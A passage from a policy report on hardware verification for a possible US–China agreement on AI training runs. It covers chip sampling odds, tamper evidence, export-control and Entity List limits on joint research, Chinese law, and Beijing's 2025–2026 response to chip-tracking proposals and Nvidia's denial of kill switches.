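Because imaging destroys the chip, inspectors can examine only a sample. A handful of chips would be too few, since a factory can use altered masks for just part of a batch. Aarne and Petrie suggest extensively testing a random sample of the finished devices, for example 1 in 1,000.

Suppose a factory slips *n* altered chips into its output, and inspectors pick each chip with probability *p*. They overlook any one altered chip with probability 1 − *p*, and all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance that they pick at least one is therefore

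*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If 1,000 chips have been altered and inspectors sample 1 chip in 1,000, the chance that they pick at least one altered chip is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. (Aarne and Petrie give the same figure, but in a footnote they mislabel the formula as the probability of picking none.) To raise the chance to 95%, inspectors would have to sample about 3 chips in 1,000.

The chance that sampling catches a cheat depends heavily on how many chips the cheat must alter. To hide the 30,000-chip training run described earlier, a state would need false counters on thousands of chips. If it altered all 30,000, even a sample of 1 in 10,000 would have a 95% chance of including at least one. But if a single altered chip is enough, a sample of 1 in 1,000 has only a 0.1% chance of including it. Harack and colleagues give the example of a chip that lets an outsider into a protected cluster and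 exposes its data. Sampling is therefore much better at showing that American attestations are true than at showing that China's own chips are safe.

The calculation also assumes that inspectors choose chips at random from a pool that includes the altered ones, that nobody alters a chip afterwards, and that an examination always reveals an alteration. If each examination of an altered chip had an independent 50% chance of revealing the alteration, the 63% would fall to 39%. Aarne and Petrie would allow inspectors to save money by imaging only some of the sampled chips. If inspectors imaged one in ten of them, the chance that they would image any of the 1,000 altered chips would be about 10%.

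The formula doesn't help against a flaw that every chip shares. Each chip would look like all the others and, if the flaw was in the design, would also match the design files. Inspectors who missed the flaw in the first chip would probably miss it in the thousandth. Ansari considers a backdoor in an entire production run the more serious threat from a state, because editing thousands of chips one at a time is too slow and expensive.

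### What the export controls take away

American rules restrict the transfer of both chips and unpublished chip designs to China. The checks that remain possible depend on where the chip is and how powerful it is.

| Check | H200s in China | Blackwell and later chips in America |
|---|---|---|
| Review of published designs | Possible | Possible |
| Review of unpublished designs and firmware source | Needs Nvidia's consent and an American licence | Needs Nvidia's consent and an American licence |
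| Imaging of sampled chips | Possible, but with no design files for comparison | Impossible without samples |
| Electrical testing | Possible | At most, questions sent over a network |
| Oversight of production | Needs access to the factory | Needs access to the factory |

The American chips that China can most easily test are those its own companies have received. Testing 1 in 1,000 of the H200s delivered to Tencent and ByteDance would use up about ten chips from each company. Chinese engineers might find a chip that differed from the rest by comparing them, but without the design files they would have trouble recognising a backdoor present in all of them. The tests would also reveal nothing about the newer chips in American data centres, whose attestations China would have to trust under a treaty.

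China has a further reason for suspicion because the H200 must pass through an American testing laboratory, where somebody could tamper with the chips. They would have to alter each chip individually, which is impractical for a whole shipment but practical for a few chips meant for a sensitive buyer. Aarne and Petrie recommend assigning devices to customers at random, so that nobody can direct an altered chip to a particular buyer.

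The factory would be hard to open to inspectors even without export controls. Harack and colleagues point out that mutual inspection could expose the trade secrets of companies such as TSMC and Nvidia, and that their home governments would see this as a threat to economic and even military security. For the H200, Chinese inspectors would also need Taiwan's permission to enter TSMC's plants there.

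#### Would a laboratory in a third country help?

If a laboratory in Switzerland examined chips from American data centres on China's behalf, China would not need to receive the chips itself. But detailed pictures of a chip reveal much of its design, and the controls on technical information would still apply to Chinese engineers in Switzerland. They would probably need an American licence to carry out the examination themselves.

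The laboratory could instead use its own staff and tell China only whether the chips matched the design files. China would then have to trust the staff, the microscope and the computer that made the comparison. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that both sides have verified, where sensitive computations could run without revealing their inputs. Such a data centre could in principle compare the pictures with the design files, but China would face the same question about whether to trust the data centre's own chips.

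China would also have to choose which chips went to Switzerland. It could request them by serial number, as American officials would under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal for random returns of exported chips. But if the designer had kept copies of the keys, the owner could send a clean duplicate with the right serial number and key. Inspectors could prevent this by marking each chip as it went into the rack. Harack and colleagues mention adhesive glitter and photographs, which work because the glitter's random pattern is hard to reproduce. But Chinese inspectors would have to enter American data centres to apply the glitter.

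A foreign laboratory would solve the problem of shipping samples to China, but China would still need the design files and access to American sites.

### Could the United States trust a Huawei chip?

The United States would face much the same problem with Huawei's Ascend chips. Before believing the chips' attestations, American inspectors would want to examine the root of trust and its firmware, watch Huawei issue the keys, and take apart randomly chosen chips from Chinese data centres. Each country's inspectors would have to assume that the other country's chip designer would help its government cheat if asked. The two conditions that Baker and colleagues set for an untrusted designer apply equally to Nvidia and Huawei.

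Washington has less to fear from the chips themselves. American data centres don't depend on Ascend chips, so a kill switch in one would not disrupt them. The United States would only need to know that the attestations were true. Sampling works fairly well for this if the cheating involves thousands of physically altered chips, but it would not detect copied keys.

Access to Chinese factories could be even harder to negotiate than access to TSMC's. The United States also restricts exports of chipmaking equipment to China, and an American inspector on a Chinese production line would see which foreign machines the factory relied on. Washington could use that knowledge to decide what to restrict next. China therefore has a reason to refuse inspections while the controls last, even if it intends to keep the agreement.

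### Tamper-proof or tamper-evident?

Some researchers doubt that any commercial chip could satisfy a suspicious government. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, argues that neither side is likely to trust a commercial vendor to resist foreign governments, let alone the vendor's own. It therefore assumes that neither country can trust a chip it did not make itself, even after inspection. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative thinks industry is unlikely to reach the level of security that states demand in arms control.

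Commercial incentives support this view. Aarne and Petrie explain that chip companies hurry to release new products, plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state, and sell to customers who are poorly equipped to judge security. Nvidia's Hopper chips have confidential computing, which protects data from the machine's operator, but Nvidia did not design it to withstand sophisticated physical attacks. Aarne and Petrie expect that sufficiently suspicious states may insist on an entirely new design, perhaps a joint one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates a delay of two years or more for new, more secure chips, including the time to convince each side that the other has not added a backdoor.

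The opposing argument is that the hardware only needs to make cheating detectable. Tamper-resistant hardware is hard to alter, while tamper-evident hardware is hard to alter without leaving traces. Ansari compares tamper evidence to the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors look for evidence that a state has broken its nuclear commitments. A state with a good laboratory can probably defeat the protections on a single chip, but it would have to do so on thousands of chips and hide the damage from inspectors.

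FlexHEG would combine both approaches. If someone broke into the enclosure, sensors would trigger deletion of the signing key, so the chip could no longer produce valid attestations. Aarne and Petrie do not expect early enclosures to be perfect, so they would add random inspections, tamper-resistant cameras and a log of every period when the device had no power. Harack and colleagues suggest sending each device a cryptographic challenge every few seconds, which would leave an attacker very little time to open the device unnoticed.

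The working draft gives a rule for when this is enough. A state that wants to cheat in secret will hold back if

*q* × *C* > *G*,

where *q* is the probability of detection, *C* is the cost of being caught and *G* is the expected gain. With the 63% chance from the sampling example, cheating pays only if the gain exceeds 63% of the cost of being caught. Several independent checks would raise *q*, so no single one has to be perfect.

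Detection also has to lead to an accusation that other governments believe. As with location checks, a missing reply or a failed signature can have an innocent cause. *C* falls if a cheat can always blame a fault, but the agreement won't last long if inspectors treat every fault as a violation. The working draft therefore recommends extensive testing to learn which false alarms are common, and an agreed procedure for investigating the rest.

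The rule works best for false attestations, because a state that forges them must avoid detection for as long as it cheats. A kill switch needs to work only once, and its owner might use it at the start of a war, when exposure would matter very little. China would discover the switch when its data centres stopped. China could reduce that danger by cutting the chips off from outside networks, passing only short, filtered messages to them for verification, and keeping American-designed chips out of its most critical data centres.

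## What do export rules forbid researchers to build together?

China's checks would depend on design files, chip samples and factory visits, and American law can restrict all of these. The main rules are the Export Administration Regulations, which cover goods and information with both civilian and military uses. They apply to much more than finished chips, but they leave a lot of research unrestricted. Whether an American and a Chinese engineer may design a verification feature together depends mostly on whether they work in public.

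The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* (Part 734) defines what the regulations cover. An item can be "subject to" the regulations and still need no licence, because the licence requirement also depends on the destination, recipient and use. The regulations don't restrict who can receive something outside their scope.

### What the rules control besides finished chips

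The regulations control hardware and also technology, meaning the information needed to develop, produce or use a product, such as an unpublished chip layout. If a chip is powerful enough to need a licence for China, the technology for making it generally needs one too. An American can release technology just by explaining it in conversation or by letting a foreigner inspect an object closely enough to learn it. A Chinese inspector might obtain technology by photographing a chip layer by layer, but would not by counting racks in a data centre.

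Releasing technology or source code to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export", which the law treats as an export to that person's country. That country is the one where the person most recently gained citizenship or permanent residency, so an engineer who was born in Shanghai and later became a Canadian citizen counts as Canadian. The rule does not apply to compiled code.

Some restrictions apply to what Americans do, even if they supply no American product. In *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), the rule that began the present chip controls, the Bureau of Industry and Security warned Americans that supporting the production of certain advanced chips in China could require a licence. Helping a Chinese factory build a root of trust into an accelerator would be close to what that rule covers, even if every file and machine were Chinese. Crowell & Moring's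 *US Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* describes a further warning, from May 2025, to Americans about supporting the training of AI models for Chinese companies. That warning could matter if researchers tested an operation counter on such a company's real training run.

Moving the project to a third country doesn't necessarily take it outside American law. Foreign-made goods bound for China generally fall under the regulations if controlled American content makes up more than 25% of their value. There is no minimum for encryption technology, so a design drawn up in Geneva would be covered if it contained any controlled American encryption technology. Under the chip controls as they stood in June 2026 (eCFR, *Regional stability*), a Chinese company that designs an accelerator with American software may also need an American licence to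 send its own layout from China to a foreign factory, unless the factory is in one of certain, mostly friendly, countries.

### Which Chinese partners are on the Entity List?

Exporters need a licence to send most organisations on the Entity List anything subject to the regulations, including ordinary items that other Chinese buyers can receive without one. The list does not forbid contact, so an American may write a paper with a listed institute's researchers if everything the American shares falls outside the regulations.

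Several obvious partners are on the Commerce Department's Entity List. The department added Huawei in 2019, the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences in 2022, and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) in March 2025, a year after BAAI hosted a meeting of Chinese and Western scientists on AI safety. The list also includes technical universities with military ties, such as Beihang University and the Harbin Institute of Technology. Tsinghua University and Peking University were not on it in late 2025. The department changes the list several times a year, so a team would need to check its partners again before each exchange.

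The restrictions may soon depend on ownership as well. In September 2025 BIS published the Affiliates Rule, which extends them to foreign companies at least 50% owned by listed parties. Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026) explains that the shares of several listed owners count together. If Huawei held 30% of a start-up and a listed institute held 20%, the rule would cover the start-up.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the rule for a year in November 2025, after a trade agreement with China. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension until 10 January 2027. An American team could therefore treat the start-up as unlisted in early December 2026 but might need a licence for the same exchange by mid-January 2027.

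### What the rules leave free

The regulations generally don't cover information that anyone can obtain and pass on, and posting information on an open website is enough to qualify. A draft also counts as published if its author sends it to co-authors or reviewers intending to make it public. American and Chinese co-authors can therefore exchange unpublished text, images and algorithms while they write. The regulations also don't cover the contents of published patents or non-proprietary descriptions of systems, so an American could explain in general terms how a root of trust works.

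A separate exclusion covers fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, provided that the researchers have accepted no restrictions for commercial or national-security reasons. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, the exclusion applies even if no journal accepts the research, as long as the researchers intended to publish it.

The exclusion covers the researchers' findings, but not controlled technology that they receive to do the work. If Nvidia lent a team an unpublished layout, the layout would remain controlled however open the project was. The team could let Nvidia check the paper for accidental disclosure of company secrets, but it would lose the exclusion if it let Nvidia block publication for other reasons. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *Fundamental Research Exclusion* tells the laboratory's staff that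 a project must also have no limits on its members' citizenship, and that the exclusion covers only technical data, so a team could not use it to ship a chip.

These conditions can be hard for verification research to meet. A team that learned how to extract a chip's secret key might want to withhold the method until the designer had fixed the flaw. Two governments might also want to keep the details of their tamper sensors secret from others. Once researchers decide to keep such a result confidential, the regulations can apply to it until the restriction ends.

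Export rules treat technical standards differently because competing companies have to write them together. The Linux Foundation's *The EAR and "Standards-Related Activities"* describes companies' fears that they might break the rules by discussing unpublished details with organisations on the Entity List. The Bureau of Industry and Security permitted some of these exchanges in September 2022 and widened the provision in July 2024. Technology released for work on a standard is now outside the regulations if the standard is public, or meant to become public, and the technology either is lightly controlled or concerns specified cryptographic functions. A common format for attestations would probably qualify, but an accelerator's layout would not.

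Encryption software is an exception to the general rule on published information. Its source code remains controlled even on a public website unless it meets extra conditions. Since 2021, the main condition has been that the publisher notify the government by e-mail if the code uses non-standard cryptography. A program that only signs and checks messages may not count as controlled encryption, because the controls target software that keeps data confidential.

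### Four tasks

#### Publishing an open specification with its source code

Researchers at an American university may, without a licence, design an operation counter and a root of trust and post the circuit description and firmware on a public website. They must first give notice of any non-standard encryption code. Anyone may then use the design, including Huawei and BAAI. Chinese co-authors can take part from the beginning if the whole team intends to publish.

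The researchers may need a licence to share controlled material that they do not intend to publish, such as details of how the counter would connect to Nvidia's existing circuits. If Nvidia gave them the material in confidence, they cannot avoid any licence requirement by publishing it.

The rules are less clear about help given after publication. If a Huawei engineer asks why the counter misses certain operations, a private answer that goes beyond the published design could release technology to a listed company. The same answer posted on an open forum would normally count as published information. Some questions may fall in between, such as a request to adapt the published design to an unpublished Huawei chip. Even if the American used only public information, the rules on support for Chinese chip production could apply.

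#### Showing an unpublished layout to a Chinese engineer in California

In the June 2026 text of the chip controls, the licence requirements for advanced accelerators and their technology do not apply to deemed exports. A Chinese citizen who works for an American chip company could therefore see the layout of an H200 or a more powerful accelerator without a licence under those controls. BIS replaced parts of the chip rules in November, so a company would need to confirm that the exemption remains.

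Other controls can still require a licence. One covers technology for chips with gate-all-around transistors, in which the gate surrounds the channel that carries the current. The H200 does not use these transistors, but the newest manufacturing processes do. An exemption for some foreign employees generally excludes Chinese citizens, though a separate general licence covers some employees who already held their jobs. The company would also have to check the national-security controls on processor technology.

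The exemption suits an employee who stays in California better than a member of a joint verification team. If the engineer sends or carries the layout to Beijing, that is an ordinary export and needs a licence. If the engineer works for Huawei or BAAI, showing them the layout would probably count as releasing it to a listed organisation. It is unclear how BIS would treat a visiting engineer from an unlisted Chinese university who was expected to report back on whether the design was safe.

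The exemption also covers deemed re-exports, which are releases made outside the United States to a national of a third country. It might let a Chinese engineer examine American layouts at the Swiss laboratory discussed earlier, but the engineer could not take the detailed pictures home without a licence. A bare report that the chips matched their design would reveal little or no technology, so it could probably go to Beijing without one.

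#### Sending a controlled accelerator to a Beijing laboratory

Sending even a single advanced chip on loan to a Chinese laboratory requires a licence. BIS might grant one for an H200 but would almost certainly refuse one for a Blackwell chip. If the laboratory belonged to BAAI, the Entity List would impose a further licence requirement. Sending the chip to the laboratory's branch in Singapore would also require a licence, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D5 and Macau headquartered* (2026) explains.

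Users can't freely transfer the H200s already in China either. If Tencent gave ten of its chips to a state laboratory for imaging, American law would treat this as an in-country transfer, which needs permission as an export does.

American colleagues could have trouble even logging in from abroad. Tang and Tran of the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank, report in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) that H200 licences require disclosure of remote users and prohibit unauthorised access by third parties. A joint team would have to name its remote members in the application.

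The laboratory could instead log in to a chip that stayed in the United States. The November rule on remote access applies to data centres that supply far more computing, so a test on a few chips would fall below its threshold. Tang and Tran note that foreign use of computers inside the United States raises separate legal questions, which Congress has considered settling with a new law.

An operating licence would also create a problem after delivery. The regulations treat a key that renews permission to use hardware like the hardware itself, and an export licence for the chip also covers its keys. But if a chip needed no export licence when it was shipped and the United States later imposed a licence requirement, for example by adding the buyer to the Entity List, each later renewal would need approval. Washington could then legally stop the chip by refusing approval.

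#### Testing verification firmware on a Huawei Ascend chip

American law may forbid the test even though the chip is Chinese. *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)*, from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) and dated 13 May 2025, warns that Huawei's Ascend chips were probably developed or produced in violation of American export controls. A designer that uses American software may need a licence to send a layout to the factory, and a factory that uses American equipment may need one to send the chips back, and BIS presumes that violations of this kind occurred.

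General Prohibition 10 bars people from dealing with an item when they know of a violation connected to it. Arnold & Porter's *Rescind and Replace* (2025) quotes the rule, which covers buying, storing, using, lending and servicing the item, among other things. Loading firmware onto an Ascend chip and running it would count as use. BIS's guidance also makes it hard to claim ignorance. According to Lichtenbaum (2025), in *Unpacking The BIS Guidance On Chinese AI Chip Use*, BIS has in effect notified everyone, in the United States and abroad, that the chips are suspect. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* lists the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D as examples and says the list is not exhaustive.

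An American laboratory may publish the firmware without using an Ascend chip, and Huawei may download it. The laboratory would need a licence to send Huawei unpublished firmware that is subject to the regulations. Before running the firmware on an Ascend chip, the laboratory should get permission from BIS or evidence that the chip was made with the required licences.

BIS appears willing to tolerate a party that obtains an individual chip solely to study its technical capabilities, for instance by taking it apart, though a laboratory would need to confirm that the 2025 guidance still applies. Developing firmware with Huawei and testing it on a working cluster would go beyond that kind of study. A Chinese team could run published firmware on Ascend chips and publish the results for Americans to read, but the guidance applies in principle to users abroad as well.

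#### Would the government give a ruling?

These answers apply general rules to hypothetical projects and are not official rulings on joint verification work. Part 734 contains no exclusion for checking compliance with an international agreement. A team can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on whether its project needs a licence, or for a classification of its software or hardware.

Even an advisory opinion or classification might not settle every question, because the export regulations bar anyone from relying on either as a determination that an item is subject to the regulations. A team that planned to publish its work would want an answer on that point. The two governments could remove the doubt by writing an exclusion for agreed verification projects, or BIS could issue licences for named partners and technologies.

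### What Chinese law could forbid

Even with American permission, a Chinese engineer would still have to follow Chinese law. China's Export Control Law of 2020 covers technical data related to controlled goods, and applies when a Chinese citizen or organisation gives such data to a foreigner, even if nothing is shipped across the border. The government also keeps a catalogue of technologies whose export it prohibits or restricts. Whether a particular Ascend layout is controlled would depend on the list of controlled goods, the catalogue, and the technology the layout revealed.

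China's state-secrets law could be a firmer obstacle. The authorities can classify scientific and technical information, which nobody may then send abroad without approval. A chip design that Huawei regards as only confidential could become a state secret if the authorities decided that it affected national security. American inspectors might then need Beijing's approval, as well as Huawei's consent, to see the design.

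China's Data Security Law of 2021 restricts transfers of "important data" abroad, which generally require a government security assessment. The results of a test on one isolated chip may not count as important data. Logs from a large Chinese data centre are more likely to, particularly if they reveal its location, capacity or customers, and a treaty would need some of that information.

Chinese rules on software vulnerabilities, also from 2021, create a more practical difficulty. If a vulnerability in a network product is undisclosed, they forbid people to share it with any foreign organisation or individual except the product's supplier. If those rules covered the device, a Chinese researcher who broke an Ascend's root of trust could report the flaw to Huawei, but not privately to an American teammate. A Chinese researcher who found a flaw in an Nvidia product could tell Nvidia, but might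 not be allowed to tell the American university running the joint test.

In April 2025 China also banned exports of dual-use items to 16 American organisations. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026) reports that China extended its suspension of this ban for two months from 10 November 2026, though exporters must still apply for licences during the suspension. Xinhua's *China extends suspension of unreliable entity list measures on certain U.S. firms* (2026) describes a matching extension of the suspension for 11 American entities that China had barred from trade and new investment. Both suspensions will expire at about the same time as the American one on affiliates, so a joint project involving any of these organisations could lose its legal basis in both countries in the same week.

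### Is verification a good subject for joint research?

The law is only one reason to avoid a project. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025), in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, compare four areas of safety work by the risk that cooperation could advance dangerous AI capabilities in general, help a rival catch up, expose sensitive information, or give a rival an opportunity to do harm. They judge verification research and shared protocols less challenging than shared infrastructure or joint evaluations of AI models.

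Bucknall and colleagues argue for cooperating on verification because measuring a system need not make it more capable. For example, a method that confirms how much computing a training run used would probably not help anyone train a better model. Joint development could also make each side more willing to trust the result. The researchers think cooperation should begin as low in the technical stack as possible, because a trustworthy program is of limited use on hardware that one side distrusts.

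Hardware is also where Bucknall and colleagues see the most trouble. Designers of verification hardware may have to reveal details of existing chips, and inspectors in a data centre could learn about its security systems. A dishonest partner could plant a "verification backdoor" that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and offering large rewards to anyone who finds a flaw. They also note that some proposed mechanisms work independently of the accelerator's design. FlexHEG is an attempt at such a mechanism.

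None of the four criteria covers whether a project is legal. Bucknall and colleagues mention export controls only in a footnote on chips and in a description of the checks that universities already make on foreign partners and controlled items. Their favourable rating therefore concerns security risks and does not mean that researchers may legally do the work.

The four criteria and American export law often agree. An unpublished accelerator layout, for example, is both sensitive and controlled, while an open attestation protocol is neither. The criteria and the law differ over physical tests. Lending BAAI one H200 to measure how quickly the chip responds to a landmark server would teach BAAI little about building AI, and BAAI could publish all the results. The experiment would be fairly safe by the four criteria, but American law would still require a licence, which BIS would probably refuse.

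## How has China responded to chip location proposals?

The Chinese government's best-known response so far has been hostile. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoors in the H20, a chip designed to meet American export limits. The CAC gave American calls for chip tracking as one of its reasons. If the Chinese government distrusts the whole idea, a licence for joint work would be of little use. Washington could reduce any distrust created by those calls by dropping them, but this would change much less if the distrust has other sources.

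### From the bill to the summons

The main events of 2025 fell within twelve weeks:

- 9 May: Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, which got little media attention at the time, according to Asia Times.
- Mid-July: The Trump administration let Nvidia resume the H20 sales to China that it had blocked in April.
- 21 July: China's Ministry of State Security warned on the messaging app WeChat that some foreign chips, devices and software might contain deliberate backdoors.
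- Later that week: The White House published an AI Action Plan that recommended exploring location verification to keep advanced chips out of "countries of concern".
- 28–29 July: American and Chinese officials held trade talks in Sweden.
- 29 July: Reuters reported that Nvidia had ordered 300,000 H20s from TSMC, worth about $3.6 billion.
- 31 July: The CAC summoned Nvidia.

The CAC said that serious security problems with Nvidia's chips had recently come to light, and that American lawmakers had called for "tracking and positioning" functions on exported advanced chips. It also said American AI experts had disclosed that Nvidia's tracking and "remote shutdown" technologies were mature. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. Neither the full translation of the statement in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) nor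 the summary by the official news agency, Xinhua's *China's cyberspace watchdog summons Nvidia over H20 chip security risks* (2025), names a lawmaker or an expert, or describes any test of an H20.

Under Chinese law a summons is not a penalty. The likely fine for leaving a security flaw unrepaired was at most 500,000 yuan, roughly the price of six H20s. A formal cybersecurity review was a greater threat to Nvidia. The CAC had not begun one when it summoned the company, but Geopolitechs thought one might follow. The CAC had opened a review of the American memory-chip maker Micron on 31 March 2023 and announced on 21 May that the company had failed. Some operators of critical infrastructure then had to remove Micron's products, and other Chinese companies became wary of buying them.

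### Which experts did the regulator mean?

The CAC probably had in mind a Reuters report of 5 May 2025. It did not cite the report, but the lawmakers and experts in it closely match those the CAC described. John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House committee on China, told Reuters that the technology for building location tracking into Nvidia's chips "already exists". Tim Fist of the Institute for Progress said such tracking would show which country a chip was in. Bill Foster and the independent experts who thought Nvidia's chips already had much of the technology, as TechSpot notes, also fit the description.

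The phrase "remote shutdown" is harder to trace. It may come from Foster's proposals, since he wanted chips to need time-limited licences as well as prove their location. A Chinese official could fairly call the expiry of such a licence a remote shutdown. In a talk that May, *Regulation of Frontier Models, Confidential Computing & AI Alignment* (Foster, 2025), he presented both ideas as ways to stop smuggling and also proposed international cooperation on licensing GPUs.

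These people were describing what Nvidia could do with its hardware, and none of them claimed to have found a tracker or an off switch in an H20. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had said in May that it was impossible to find the chips after their sale. In a column quoted by Asia Times, the Chinese technology writer Wang Xinxi argued that Nvidia might already have added location tracking before any law required it, because its chips have encrypted private areas that could hide a backdoor. Another commentator cited Zhou Hongyi, chairman of the security company Qihoo 360, as saying that somebody could implant malicious code during manufacturing, packaging or testing.

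### Nvidia's case against kill switches

Nvidia denied the accusation the same day. A spokesperson said its chips had no backdoors "that would give anyone a remote way to access or control them" (Tang, 2025, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang hauled before China's cyber cops*).

On 5 August David Reber, Nvidia's chief security officer, published a longer answer in English and Chinese. "Nvidia GPUs do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", he wrote (quoted in Sun, 2025). According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia defiant over backdoors and kill switches in GPUs*, he called such features permanent flaws and a gift to hackers. If Washington could switch off a chip, an attacker who stole the key or found a weakness could do the same, and the owner could not remove the circuit. CPO Magazine's *Nvidia Denies Chinese Accusations of Backdoor “Kill Switch” in AI Chips* notes that Reber used the Clipper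 Chip as a warning. The American government promoted this encryption chip, which had a backdoor for its own investigators, in the 1990s.

Reber was also urging policymakers in Washington to drop proposals for hardware that tracks or disables chips. His argument is strong against kill switches but weaker against location checks. A location check gives nobody control over the chip, so a chip could be traceable without having a backdoor in Nvidia's sense.

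The CAC published no evidence of a backdoor when it summoned Nvidia, and does not appear to have published any since. The public case against the H20 therefore rests on what American politicians and engineers said they wanted or could build. The chip could still have a backdoor, since hidden circuits are hard to find.

### From criticism to purchasing limits

State media soon joined in. Meng Fanzhe, a commentary editor at the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's main newspaper, wrote a commentary entitled "How Can I Trust You, Nvidia?" for the paper's WeChat account. It was published with a video and written in a chatty style meant to spread online. On 1 August outlets around the world reported that the newspaper had published the commentary, but China Media Project, a research group that studies the Chinese press, found that it had never appeared there. The group considers the piece official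 pressure, but much less authoritative than a printed commentary, which would have signalled the leadership's views.

Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, went further on 10 August. It called the H20 unsafe, outdated and bad for the environment, and concluded that consumers could choose not to buy it, according to Reuters' *Nvidia H20 chips ‘unsafe for China’, says Chinese state media* (2025). It based the security claim on a 1992 American surveillance initiative and the bill introduced in May, as Tech Edition (2025) reported. The environmental claim was based on the chip's efficiency. According to ChinaTalk's *H20 Hate From Official China*, the account credited the H20 with 0.37 trillion operations a second per watt, against 0.5 to 1 trillion for advanced GPUs. The complaints that the chip was outdated and bad for the environment did not depend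 on American proposals to track chips.

By then officials were also pressuring buyers. Over several weeks Chinese authorities had sent companies notices discouraging use of the H20, most strongly for government and national-security work, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The authorities also summoned ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and others to explain why they relied on the chip, according to Durdu's *Why the U.S. Chip Security Act raises alarms*, an opinion piece for the state broadcaster CGTN.

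The pressure then spread to other chips. In September 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that the CAC had told companies including Alibaba and ByteDance to cancel orders for Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian neither confirmed nor denied the report. He referred the question to "competent authorities" and said that China opposed discrimination against particular countries in trade and technology, according to People's Daily Online's *China always opposes discriminatory practices against specific countries* (2025). Around November Beijing banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres to support domestic suppliers, according to a Next Web report cited in The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026).

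Beijing has treated the H200 in much the same way. By 11 May 2026 the US Commerce Department had approved the sale of more than 800,000 H200s and comparable AMD chips to Chinese companies, including 75,000 for Alibaba and 43,000 for Baidu. Only a small fraction reached the mainland. Nvidia told its regulators in August that the Chinese government was restricting the sales, according to an Associated Press report carried by Gândul's *Cea mai valoroasă companie de cipuri din lume, Nvidia*. Beijing was reluctant, according to Dhar in *议员披露：Nvidia 获准向与中国军方及 Megaspeed 关联公司出售芯片*, because it wanted to promote Chinese technology and was wary of the chips' compulsory detour through the United States.

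### The reaction to the tracking requirement

No Chinese official appears to have commented by early December 2026 on Nvidia's 30 November decision to require newer cloud companies outside the United States to run its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. The decision was covered in Chinese by World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*, which noted that the tool has no built-in GPS tracker or remote off switch. A few days of silence mean little, especially since the requirement applies outside China.

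Earlier that month, Chinese officials had not objected to location checks when given the chance. On 11 November, a reporter asked the Foreign Ministry about renewed calls in Congress for tighter chip controls. The bills concerned included the Chip Security Act. The ministry's spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, said only that China's position on American chips was "consistent", as etnet's *【ＡＩ泡沫】黃仁勳事件下美官員促收緊對華先進AI芯片限制，北京：對相關問題立場一貫* (2026) reported.

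Guo said far more six days later about the American rule on remote access to chips. According to Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China’s access to AI chips*, he called it "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and accused Washington of interfering in China's trade with other countries. He objected that the United States was denying Chinese companies the use of its chips, whereas the complaint in the summer of 2025 had been that the chips were unsafe.

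### What do Chinese experts say about verification in an agreement?

These statements all concern American control over American chips. An agreement on training runs would raise a different question, because China would help set the rules and would receive evidence about American data centres as well as supplying evidence about its own.

Some evidence of Chinese attitudes comes from the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026. In *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026), Alvin Wang Graylin of the Asia Society writes that several people he spoke to there volunteered support for an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency and perhaps linked to the United Nations. Speakers at a session on cooperation argued that the two countries could use common protocols and recognise each other's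 tests without adopting the same laws. But Graylin's contacts doubted that the United States would keep an agreement. As a gesture of goodwill, they most often asked for Chinese companies to be removed from sanctions and export-control lists, including the Entity List.

These were private conversations with people Graylin mostly does not name, so nothing said in them commits the Chinese government. The proposed standard also concerns tests of AI models, so a government could welcome it and still refuse to let foreigners query its chips or enter its data centres.

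The agreement's purpose would also matter. Graylin found Chinese regulators mainly concerned with information security and the content models produce. He expects proposals about losing control of AI to make little progress, and thinks joint work against cyber, biological and chemical misuse is more promising. Paul Triolo, writing in the same collection, saw attitudes starting to change and regarded Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety at the conference as groundbreaking. If Triolo is right, an agreement to report large training runs would be easier to justify in Beijing, since such reporting is usually meant to warn of dangerously capable models.

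In August 2025, a state-affiliated outlet published an analysis in which Chinese cybersecurity specialists called for stronger reviews to find backdoors and firmware flaws in imported chips, according to MLex's *Chinese experts flag data theft, AI security risks* (2025). The specialists wanted to protect Chinese users, but China would need the same reviews before relying on an American chip's attestations.

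### Did the location proposals cause the distrust?

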